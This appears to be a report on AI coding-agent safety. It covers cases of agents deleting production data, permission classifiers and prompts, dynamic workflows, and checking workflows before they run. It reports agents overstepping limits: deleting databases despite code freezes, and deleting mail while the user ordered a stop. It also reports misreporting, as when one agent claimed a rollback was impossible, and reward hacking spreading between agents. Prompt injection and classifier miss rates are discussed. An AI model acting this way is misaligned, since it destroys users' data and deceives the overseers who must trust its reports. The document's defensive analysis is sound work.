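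Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. These statements can both be true, but a customer can hardly rely on a copy whose existence the host can't confirm for 30 hours.

Other details, including the task and the file that held the token, come only from Crane. Why the agent deleted the data is even less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Futurism rightly warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's explanation of itself. One rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, which manages versions of source code, so its wording doesn't cover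 a request to a hosting company. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Replit, OpenClaw and a Swedish television season

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent then reported that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin tried one, and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. If he had relied on that report, he might have given up data that he could still recover.

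Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data. Fortune (2025) reports that the company responded by separating development and production databases automatically, improving its rollback systems and building a planning-only mode. The details of the freeze come from Lemkin, though Masad acknowledged the complaint in his reply.

The account of the second case comes almost entirely from one person, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-ended personal agent, to her e-mail and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she explains that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to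 fit the limited text a model can take in at once. The shortened conversation no longer included her instruction.

A screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear out old mail while Yue told it three times in three minutes to stop. She finally ran to her computer to stop it. TechBriefly (2026) reports a loss of more than 200 e-mails. The compaction explanation is Yue's own, and she was not sure it was complete. She had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but wrote in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she might have missed something.

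The third case probably involved no AI. On 14 October 2026, Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026) summarized a report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. Unnamed sources had told the paper that a production company gave an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted a fully edited season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about any AI. On the same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the AI claim disputed.

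Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again, which delays the premiere from November into 2027. Like the original claim, TV4's finding is one party's word, but only TV4's finding comes with a named spokesperson. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gave TV4's explanation under the headline, but the body of the article still described the incident as an AI deletion.

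### Which ordinary practice would have helped

None of the practices in this table is new or specific to AI:

| Practice | PocketOS | Replit | OpenClaw | Swedish season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Yes, if limited to staging or to domains | Yes, if they excluded production | Yes, because making suggestions needs only read access | Unclear |
| Separate test and live systems | Not enough, because the token reached both | Yes | No, because Yue connected the live inbox on purpose | Unclear |
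| Delayed deletion | An outage, but no lost data | Data recoverable, as it was by rollback | Mail recoverable | Probably |
| Independent backups | Only recent changes lost | Only recent changes lost | Only recent mail lost | Yes, if they had worked |
| Confirmation enforced outside the model | Yes, if a person read it properly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Lemkin and Yue had both relied on instructions to the model to restrain it. Crane similarly complains that Cursor's safety rules are "advisory, not enforcing". A confirmation requirement is enforced only when another program withholds the action until a person agrees, as the permission prompts in coding tools are meant to do, or when a monitor can block the action at run time.

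Such a program can have faults too. Crane cites a December 2025 bug in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading, and says a Cursor employee publicly acknowledged it. A person can also approve the wrong thing. If PocketOS's agent had asked to delete "a staging volume", a busy developer might well have agreed. The confirmation should therefore show the volume's name and environment from the host's records.

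Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. After the incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay and also delayed the deletion of backups. A delay seems sensible for an interface that unattended scripts also use, since a request for confirmation would stop them. It only helps if someone notices the deletion in time, and at PocketOS, Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes.

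It also covers only deletions that go through Railway. An agent with access to the database can delete everything in it without deleting the volume. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data this way asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The customer was told that the two situations are very different, because Railway's safeguards are for events such as the loss of a volume. Protection against deletion inside the database requires a separate copy that the agent's credentials can't change or delete.

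### Why tests of the task would have passed

If PocketOS had tested the agent on 300 staging tasks, a tester would have checked whether each task got done and almost certainly would have seen nothing alarming. The deletion required a combination of a credential mismatch, a powerful token the agent could reach, and a model that responded by deleting storage.

If a mismatch occurs in one task in 200 and the agent responds to one mismatch in 50 by deleting data, a deletion happens once in 10,000 tasks on average. Running 300 tests then has about a 3% chance of showing one. If the test machine lacks the file with the token, this sequence of steps can't happen there, so no number of tests will reveal it.

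Yue's weeks of good results had the same weakness. The test inbox resembled the real one in every way that mattered for judging e-mails, but it was too small to trigger compaction. To catch the problem in testing, she would have needed to know beforehand that size mattered, much as the Remote Agent's testers would have needed to know which thread timings to reproduce.

When Crane raised the alarm, Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion should not have been possible and added, "We have evals for this". He was probably referring to the tests that Abdelwahab describes, which continually check Railway's own agent. That agent uses a fixed set of tools and submits destructive changes for review. Cursor's agent called the API directly, so test results for Railway's agent did not apply to it.

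### Starting from what the credentials permit

Hazard analysis for fixed automation follows the design and asks what could go wrong at each step. An agent that composes its steps as it goes offers no such design, but the analyst can still find out what its credentials allow:

1. List every credential the agent could reach, including those in configuration files, old scripts and logged-in programs, and not only those somebody gave it.
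2. For each credential, list the operations it permits and the systems they affect.
3. For each operation, ask what the worst use of it would do, how quickly, and whether anyone could undo it.
4. Where the answer is unacceptable, remove or narrow the credential, or add a delay, a backup or an outside confirmation.

The list stays manageable because it ignores the order of steps. The shop's refund agent could combine its 20 tools in trillions of sequences, but an analyst has only 20 tools to examine, or a few hundred operations if each tool covers many. The analyst also needs to know only that the agent can delete a volume, not why a model might do so.

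The crucial information about the PocketOS hazard was available in advance. On 13 April, eleven days before the deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume and asked for help in another forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee answered that volumeDelete is immediate and permanent, with no grace period, and pointed to the documentation. Anyone who knew this, and knew that a token allowed the operation, could have identified the hazard, whether the likely cause was an agent, a faulty script or a tired developer.

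The first two steps are the difficult ones. Crane's team did not know that the file mattered or what the token could do. An analyst can find out what a token permits by trying it on a throwaway project. A name such as "domains" only indicates its intended use.

Such a list misses some harms. A single refund of 190 euros looks harmless, but the same permission can be used for ten of them. A misleading e-mail to a customer also requires the same permission as a helpful one. Some credentials can create further credentials, so the analyst has to trace the whole chain. If the agent has a shell on a developer's laptop, the accurate entry is "anything this developer can do", which is a good reason to give the agent its own machine and user account with little on them.

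### What incident counts can and cannot show

The deletions above are certain enough to prove that such failures happen and to show which safeguards were missing. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data-security products, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. This count can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in the same period. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if they carried out a million tasks, and one in 5.3 million if they carried out a billion.

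A rising incident count is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect more use or more reporting. Incident lists leave out attempted deletions that a narrowly scoped token or a confirmation prompt stopped, because people rarely report them. The lists therefore can't show how often these safeguards work.

Reporting is very uneven. Of the 24 public incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will have more entries, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Ranking companies by these counts would penalize those that look harder and publish more.

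OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehaviour by 16 October 2026, Fortune reported that month. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. OpenAI initially did not disclose another episode, in which its agents wrote thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki. The company's reason, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, was that the episode resembled cases it had already shared. That may be a fair reason not to write another detailed report, but a count that leaves out similar cases does not show how often they happen.

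Outside researchers found the wiki posts, and Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that they had since traced the agents' activity to other websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI promised a framework for deciding what to report. An earlier Fortune (2026) article notes that no US legislation required the disclosure, while the EU's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents and two days to report the most severe.

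Individual entries can also be wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), part of a monitor whose summaries are AI-generated, records permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss and is dated the day Crane announced the recovery. First reports tend to be the most dramatic, and someone has to correct the entry later. An analyst who collected cases in mid-October might have included the Swedish season too.

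An organisation that runs its own agents can get better numbers, because it can log every task and every attempted deletion, including those a safeguard blocked. Twelve blocked deletions in 10,000 tasks would mean one for about every 830 tasks, and a public incident list would include none of them.

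## Coding agents that write their own orchestration scripts

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database chose its commands one at a time, so nobody could have read its plan beforehand. Since late May 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has been able to write down part of such a plan. For a large task, Claude writes a program called a dynamic workflow, and separate software, the runtime, executes it. The program starts other agents, passes results between them and determines which step comes next. On 1 October, GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a public preview of a similar feature for the Copilot assistant.

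A person can read such a program before it runs, which restores some of the review that ordinary automation gets. However, the program determines only how the agents work together. Each agent still chooses its own commands during the run, which can involve up to 1,000 agents.

### A script that answers complaints

Without a script, Claude coordinates the other agents itself, deciding turn by turn what to start next. Every result goes into its context window, the text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) names three problems this causes in long jobs. Claude may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, whereas a loop written in code starts an agent for each item. It favours its own findings when it has to judge them. It also loses constraints when the software shortens the conversation, which is how Summer Yue explained the loss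 of her e-mails.

Sizikov (2026), in *Dynamic Workflows*, had Copilot turn a customer-support process into a script. In simplified notation, and without the error handling, it looks roughly like this:

```
phase("Translate")
translation = agent("translator", message)

phase("Sentiment")
analysis = agent("sentiment", translation)
mood = analysis.sentiment or "Neutral"

phase("Respond")
reply = agent(responder_for[mood], translation)
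```

The word "phase" only labels what follows, so that people can watch the progress. One agent translates the customer's message into English, and another labels it positive, negative or neutral. The script then uses a table to choose an agent to acknowledge praise, support an unhappy customer or give information. In Sizikov's test, a customer wrote in Spanish that an order had arrived broken. The sentiment agent labelled the message negative, and the support agent apologized in Spanish.

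The line that sets the mood has a questionable default. If the sentiment agent fails, the script treats the message as neutral, so a furious customer gets the information agent. Sizikov's script marks such a run as degraded but still returns the reply. An attentive reader can spot this default in a minute, while a test would reveal it only if somebody made the sentiment agent fail. However, reading the script cannot show how often that agent mistakes sarcasm for praise.

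### What a reviewer can see

Before a run, the command-line version of Claude Code can show the planned phases and let the user start the run, cancel it or read the raw script. According to Anthropic's documentation, every run also writes its script to a file. A user can compare this script with one from an earlier run, or edit it and ask Claude to run the edited version. Vonk (2026), in *Dynamic workflows*, notes that each agent starts with an empty context and receives only the prompt that the script passes to it. A reviewer who reads the script can therefore see most of what the agents will work from, but not the text that the script fills in from earlier results.

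A user can also save a script in the project's folder, which shares it with everyone who has a copy of the project. The script is then a frozen workflow, and a team can review and version-control it like the rest of the project. Copilot similarly keeps a new workflow within the current session until someone moves it to the project's shared folder.

When a user runs a saved workflow by name, or one that came with Claude Code or a plug-in, Claude Code's approval prompt includes an option not to ask again in that project. The prompt omits this option for a script that Claude has just written for the current task, which is sensible because nobody can have reviewed the script before. But the exemption is tied to the workflow's name and the project folder, not to a particular version of the file, so its safety depends on how well the team controls changes to that file.

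Claude Code also stops scripts from reading the clock or drawing random numbers, so a script that needs the date has to receive it as an input. Given the same input and the same answers from its agents, a script makes the same calls every time. The restriction exists so that when a user restarts an interrupted run, Claude Code can usually reuse the saved results of agents that had finished. It also helps a reviewer, because any difference between two runs of the same script with the same input must come from the agents. A run started from scratch gets new answers, and one different answer can send the script down another branch.

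Some faults are easy to overlook even in a short script. When an agent fails during a large batch, the script receives an empty result in its place and continues. The documentation's example drops these empty results at the end. An audit of 400 web pages written this way could report on only 397 of them without mentioning the other three, so a reviewer should look for a line in the script that counts missing results. A script can also require each answer to follow a certain format, and the call fails if the agent hasn't produced that format after five attempts. This check would catch a refund record with no amount, but it wouldn't detect an incorrect amount.

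### Runs that start without a reader

Reviewers can use these features only if somebody looks before the run starts, and often nobody has to. In auto mode, a classifier makes most permission decisions. PromptArmor's *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows?* reported in June 2026 that users in this mode had to confirm only the first workflow they ever ran, and that later ones started without confirmation in any project. It also reported that the ultracode setting, which lets Claude decide when a task needs a workflow, removed the first confirmation too. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends auto mode for the best experience.

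Claude Code never shows the prompt when a program calls it without a person present, although permission rules still apply. Copilot's command for running a workflow from the command line also shows no permission prompts, so the user has to allow the agents' tools in advance.

Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service, on 9 October. Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) notes that they are on by default under the new configuration, so an agent that a company moves to it can start runs without being asked. The service has no enforced approval step. A company can tell the agent to describe its plan and wait for approval, but this is only an instruction to the model, and that kind of restraint failed for Yue and Lemkin.

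Vonk recounts that the word "workflow" in an ordinary request used to launch many agents by accident, and that Anthropic changed the trigger word to "ultracode" in June. The new word works only when a person types it, not when it appears in a scheduled task or a comment on somebody's code, which makes it harder for an outsider to start a run.

### A promise about permissions

A script leaves its agents free to choose commands, so the damage they can do is limited by their permissions. Anthropic's documentation used to state that agents in a workflow ran in acceptEdits mode, whatever mode the user's session was in. In that mode, an agent can edit files in the project and run a short list of commands without asking for approval.

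PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, tested this on version 2.1.168 in June. It reports in *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* that the agents inherited the session's permission mode instead. If the user had turned off permission checks, the workflow's agents also ran without them and could execute shell commands, use the network and change files outside the project.

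The documentation no longer includes that promise. It now states that the agents follow the user's permission rules and that Claude Code chooses their mode by its general rules for subagents (agents started by another agent). An organisation that wants restricted agents therefore has to set and test the restrictions itself.

Any organisation that approved dynamic workflows based on the old text had a false premise in its assurance case. Reviewing the scripts would not have revealed the error, because it concerned the runtime. The organisation could have found it with a simple experiment, by starting a workflow with one agent in an unrestricted session, giving the agent a harmless command that should require approval under acceptEdits, and checking whether a prompt appeared.

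### Prompts that people click through

The traditional protection is to ask the user before each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. These high rates are weak evidence that users are careless, since most commands are safe.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers each worked through a coding session. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

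Anthropic's classifier, the model that allows or blocks commands in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89.0%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Using a tester alongside the classifier would have raised the share caught to 89.6%, and 110 commands would have passed both.

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and developers protecting their own database would probably do better than testers with nothing at stake. But that difference in motivation alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Real users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

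The classifier makes errors in both directions, and the rates depend heavily on the test:

| What the classifier had to judge | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
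| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation | Not published | Missed 12% before Anthropic's fixes, 7% after |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday work because it comes from real mistakes, not invented attacks. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change does not authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse than manual review for people who check every action carefully, and advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

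Small error rates matter in large runs. Suppose a workflow starts 200 agents, each takes 50 actions that need a decision, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. A run then contains one dangerous action on average. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, one gets through about every six runs. The classifier would also block about 40 harmless actions per run, which would slow the agents down but do no damage.

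### Approving the plan and approving the action

Users look at plans more critically than at individual permission requests. According to the August figures, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of the requests. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch, because it covers plans of all kinds and people also reject a plan when they prefer a different solution.

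Reviewing the plan also takes less work than reviewing each action. In the run with 200 agents, a person who spent five seconds on each of the 10,000 actions would need about 14 hours, while the script that starts the agents may fit on two pages.

A script can reveal dangers that are hard to see in a stream of individual actions, each reasonable by itself. For example, a web page can contain hidden instructions that take over an agent, so Anthropic recommends that agents which read untrusted public text be unable to take high-privilege actions, which other agents should take instead. A reviewer can read the script to check whether it gives the two jobs to different agents.

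Other dangers don't appear in the plan. For example, a script may tell an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent may do that by deleting the test. A person who approved the script has not meaningfully approved the deletion. It is sensible for people to approve the plan while permissions and an automatic check control the actions. A person would be asked only about the few actions that could do serious and irreversible harm, because people are more likely to read each question if they get three a day instead of three hundred.

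### Twice as many changes, less human review

Developers have another chance to catch mistakes when an agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

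Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Even so, developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. He and colleagues also found that authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These findings are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues interpret them the same way.

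It is weaker evidence that the lost review was worthless. A reversal happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it, and people may notice fewer faults when fewer of them read the code. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold with heavy AI use, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues did not have the company's records of reported problems, so they could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Their data also end a month before dynamic workflows appeared, so they don't cover cases where one developer directs hundreds of agents.

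People who run fleets of coding agents seem to have the least of their work reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but the rate for fleet operators fell below 30%. Some of this gap predates the agents, because the rate for fleet operators was already only about 50% in early 2024.

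*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews, found no support for the idea that using AI for review solves the problem of volume. But the survey can't establish causes, and the interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI.

### Whether agents can review one another

Many scripts start more agents to review the work. In a pattern Anthropic calls adversarial verification, one agent tries to refute another's output. The largest published example is the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's launch post describes about 750,000 lines of new code in eleven days, with two reviewing agents for each file and 99.8% of the existing tests passing. The new version was not yet in production when the post was published. A person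 reading 500 lines an hour would need 1,500 hours, most of a working year, to review it. Without agents as reviewers, code on this scale may realistically never be reviewed in full.

A reviewing agent that starts with an empty context hasn't seen the author's reasoning, so that reasoning can't mislead it. But agents built on the same model still share the model's blind spots. Suppose each reviewing agent misses 10% of faults. If two reviewers made independent errors, together they would miss only 1%. But if the model can't recognize 8% of faults at all, and each reviewer misses another 2% by chance, two reviewers together miss just over 8%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 8%. Using the same model to write and review would fail the condition in DO-330 that no single error may affect both a tool and its checker.

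Using different models should reduce the overlap, but the script's rule for combining their answers also matters. One of GitHub's examples asks two models whether old review comments still matter, and reports a comment only when both judge that it does. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each model independently misses 10% of the important comments, the pair misses 19%. For a safety check, one warning should normally be enough to stop a change. A reader can find the rule in the script.

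*Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a bug-finding test that Anthropic ran itself, hiding 70 bugs in a program of 116,000 lines. A single agent found 14 to 27 of them per run, while a dynamic workflow consistently found 66.

That is a large practical gain, but it may come mostly from more searching rather than from agents checking each other. If a single agent found a random 20 of the 70 bugs each time, nine runs combined would also find about 66. Some bugs are harder to find than others, so it would actually take more runs, but a workflow can start hundreds of agents. If the workflow misses the same four bugs every time, the agents probably share a blind spot, and starting more of them won't help. The figures also leave out false alarms, which developers would have to spend time on.

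### When agents see each other's cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when agents can see each other's work. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the error, but the rules forbade code written only to pass the faulty test. With one OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. Among agents that saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too.

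In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, so almost none would have reached the finished product. But the reviewer did not prevent agents from trying to cheat, and 59 of 172 did so after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". An organisation that counted only the cheats its reviewer approved would see very few and might not notice how many the reviewer had to stop.

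Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That is encouraging for users of Claude Code, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The tasks were also all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

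The cheating spread through what the agents could read, which a script partly controls. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. Dynamic workflows start every agent fresh, so a cheat does not carry over by default, but it can still spread if the script pastes one agent's code into another's prompt or if the agents work in the same folder. A script can avoid sharing a folder by giving each agent its own copy of the project.

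Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also supports keeping agents apart. Its experiments with groups of Claude agents found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. According to the paper, agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they treat each other as long-lived peers. Most scripts use agents as tools.

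Vaid found that cheating by lone agents rose from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68 when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, even though they had seen no cheat. This matters for a very common kind of script, which makes agents fix code in a loop until every test passes. If one of those tests is wrong, only a cheat can end the loop. A reviewer should check that the loop has another way out, such as letting an agent report a broken test to a person.

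A team can measure how well its reviewing agents work by copying Anthropic's bug test on a small scale. The team plants, say, 20 known faults in the files before a review and counts how many the agents find. If the agents find 18, they miss roughly 10% of faults of that kind, however many agents approved each file. The team can only plant faults it has thought of, so somebody should also read a random sample of the approved files.

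## Checking a workflow before it runs

Claude Code can run a script that nobody has read. A program could check the script before it runs. A plan validator such as VAL checks a single list of actions, but a workflow with branches allows many lists, and one with a loop may allow infinitely many. Tests cover only the paths they exercise. A checker can cover every path by working on the workflow's graph, in which each step is a node and arrows lead from it to every step that may come next.

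### From code to a graph

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts this graph from workflows built in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. Building such a model by hand was most of the work when NASA checked the Remote Agent with SPIN, and even an e-mail workflow with eight nodes takes about 60 lines in SPIN's language.

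The frameworks store the structure in different ways. A LangGraph program lists its nodes and arrows. In CrewAI the order follows mainly from a list of tasks, in AutoGen from which agent speaks after which, and Google's kit nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops. Agentproof converts all of these into one format. It labels each node as, for example, a model call, a tool, a human step or a router (a step that picks a branch), and records which tools each tool node can call. It then checks six things:

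- Some path leads from the start to every exit.
- Some path leads to an exit from every node the workflow can reach, so no run gets trapped in a loop.
- Every node except an exit has an arrow leading out.
- Every arrow out of a router carries a condition.
- The workflow contains a human step. In a stricter version, every path to a tool that the user has marked as sensitive must pass through one.
- Every tool node names its tools.

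When a check fails, Agentproof usually prints a path to the fault. In one test workflow, normal-priority emails went to a drafting step that had no arrow to the sending step, so the run would have stopped there without an error message.

Most of these checks concern layout. In *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026) add twelve rules about the purpose of each step. On a social network, for example, a ban must come from a decision step and never directly from a user's complaint. Their program gave the expected answer on 48 constructed workflows, half of them faulty, and on 168 rearranged versions. But they created the faults to break their own rules, and they acknowledge that the perfect score shows only that the program applies those rules correctly. They also compared ten agent platforms and found that four offered no checks before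 deployment.

### No payment before approval

Many safety rules restrict the order of events. A finite automaton, a machine that changes state as events arrive, can track such a rule. The rule "no payment before approval" needs three states. The automaton starts in "waiting". An approval moves it to "approved", a payment moves it to "violated", and any other event leaves it in "waiting". Once it reaches "approved" or "violated", it stays there.

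Suppose the online shop decides that a supervisor must approve every refund, not only those above 200 euros, and asks a model for a new workflow. The model produces five nodes, connected by arrows in this order: Look up, Assess, Approve, Pay and Record. But it also keeps an arrow from the old policy that goes straight from Assess to Pay for small refunds.

The checker follows the graph and the automaton together. Each time it follows an arrow to a new node, it updates the automaton's state:

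| Path so far | Automaton |
|---|---|
| Look up | waiting |
| Look up, Assess | waiting |
| Look up, Assess, Approve | approved |
| Look up, Assess, Pay | **violated** |
| Look up, Assess, Approve, Pay | approved |
| Look up, Assess, Approve, Pay, Record | approved |

The fourth row shows the violating path. Pay appears in two rows with different states, so the checker must track pairs of node and state. It explores each pair at most once, so with five nodes and three states it finishes after at most 15 pairs, even if the workflow contains loops. If the shop deletes the shortcut, the search finds no violation, which proves that no path through the graph breaks the rule.

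The search examines at most |*V*| × |*Q*| pairs, where |*V*| is the number of nodes and |*Q*| the number of states. A graph with 20 nodes has 60 pairs for this rule, compared with the trillions of sequences that the shop's agent could compose from its 20 tools. A workflow can pass only if its structure rules out some sequences of tool calls, so the search doesn't help with an agent that may call any tool at any time. That agent's graph has an arrow from every tool to every other, so the search immediately finds a payment without an approval.

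Agentproof's language has seven forms of rule, such as "never call this tool" and "after A, B must follow within *k* steps". It can't directly express the payment rule, because its "until" form doesn't allow "not". A user would instead rely on the stricter human-step check, which removes all human steps from the graph and checks whether any path to the sensitive tool remains. In the shop's graph, it would find the shortcut.

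### Eighteen test workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they had written to include common mistakes. It found structural faults in five of them: two dead ends, a loop with no way out, a badly labelled router and a tool node without tools. Because the team chose the mistakes, these numbers don't measure how common such faults are in real workflows.

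Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step. This finding is less clear-cut, because a low-risk task may not need one. The check's published precision is 75%, with one false alarm, which implies that only three of the ten findings were clearly right and six were debatable.

The team also compared the graph search with testing by simulating ten random runs of each workflow and checking them against 15 rules about order or forbidden tools. The search found the violations that these runs exposed, plus one they missed. The six checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, which is fast enough that an organisation could run them on a new workflow for every task.

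The extraction is less dependable. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognizes a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would treat a step called "supervisor_review" as a model call and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, it might accept a model call named "humanize_reply" as human approval. When a model composes the workflow, it also chooses these names. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's markers for pauses instead of names.

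The search also follows arrows whose conditions could never be true in practice. This causes false alarms, and nobody has measured how often. Some frameworks let a workflow change its graph during a run. If the graph changes, the earlier result no longer applies.

### Choosing from approved diagrams

Another approach is to restrict what the model can compose. In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) describe such a system from their company, MedFlow. Given a request such as "Send a proposal to customer X", the model picks an approved diagram, fills in the parameters and starts it. Separate software then carries out the steps. The model may also propose a bounded edit or draft a new diagram, but either must pass the system's checks before it can join the library of verified workflows.

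The most demanding of these checks uses contracts. Each step has a precondition, like the actions that VAL checks, and a postcondition, which it guarantees when it ends. For every arrow from a step *u* to a step *v*, a proof must show that in every state *σ*

Ensures*ᵤ*(*σ*) ⇒ Requires*ᵥ*(*σ*).

Suppose the Pay step requires that the order exists and that the refund is no larger than the original payment. If the step before it guarantees only that the order exists, the proof fails and the diagram is not added to the library.

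If every proof succeeds, a run that starts with the diagram's precondition satisfied will satisfy its postcondition if it finishes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the run will finish, and it assumes that every action is deterministic and fulfils its own contract. It doesn't cover diagrams with loops or parallel branches, and the behaviour of people, outside systems and AI models is assumed rather than proved. For example, a proof could show that the shop asks the bank for the right amount, but not that the bank pays it.

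The evidence so far comes from a prototype without proof checking, so it doesn't test the proofs. Proof checking was still in development when Morris and colleagues wrote their paper. In 2025 the prototype ran 8,728 workflows at three clinics, and 97.08% of them completed. "Completed" refers to just one step, creating an order in the clinic's record system. Most of the 255 failures came from that outside system, for example because a doctor lacked permission to place the order. The proofs would treat the system's behaviour as an assumption, so they probably would not have prevented these failures.

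### What a proof assistant adds

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to workflows that a model has composed freely. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the workflows and annotated each step with its preconditions and postconditions. Lean, a proof assistant, then checked whether the earlier steps supplied everything that each later step needed.

In one workflow, a step had to verify a bug fix using evidence from an earlier step. Lean's check showed that the details of the evidence would not have been available, because the workflow ran each step without the preceding conversation. A reader could easily have approved the instructions, since they mentioned the evidence.

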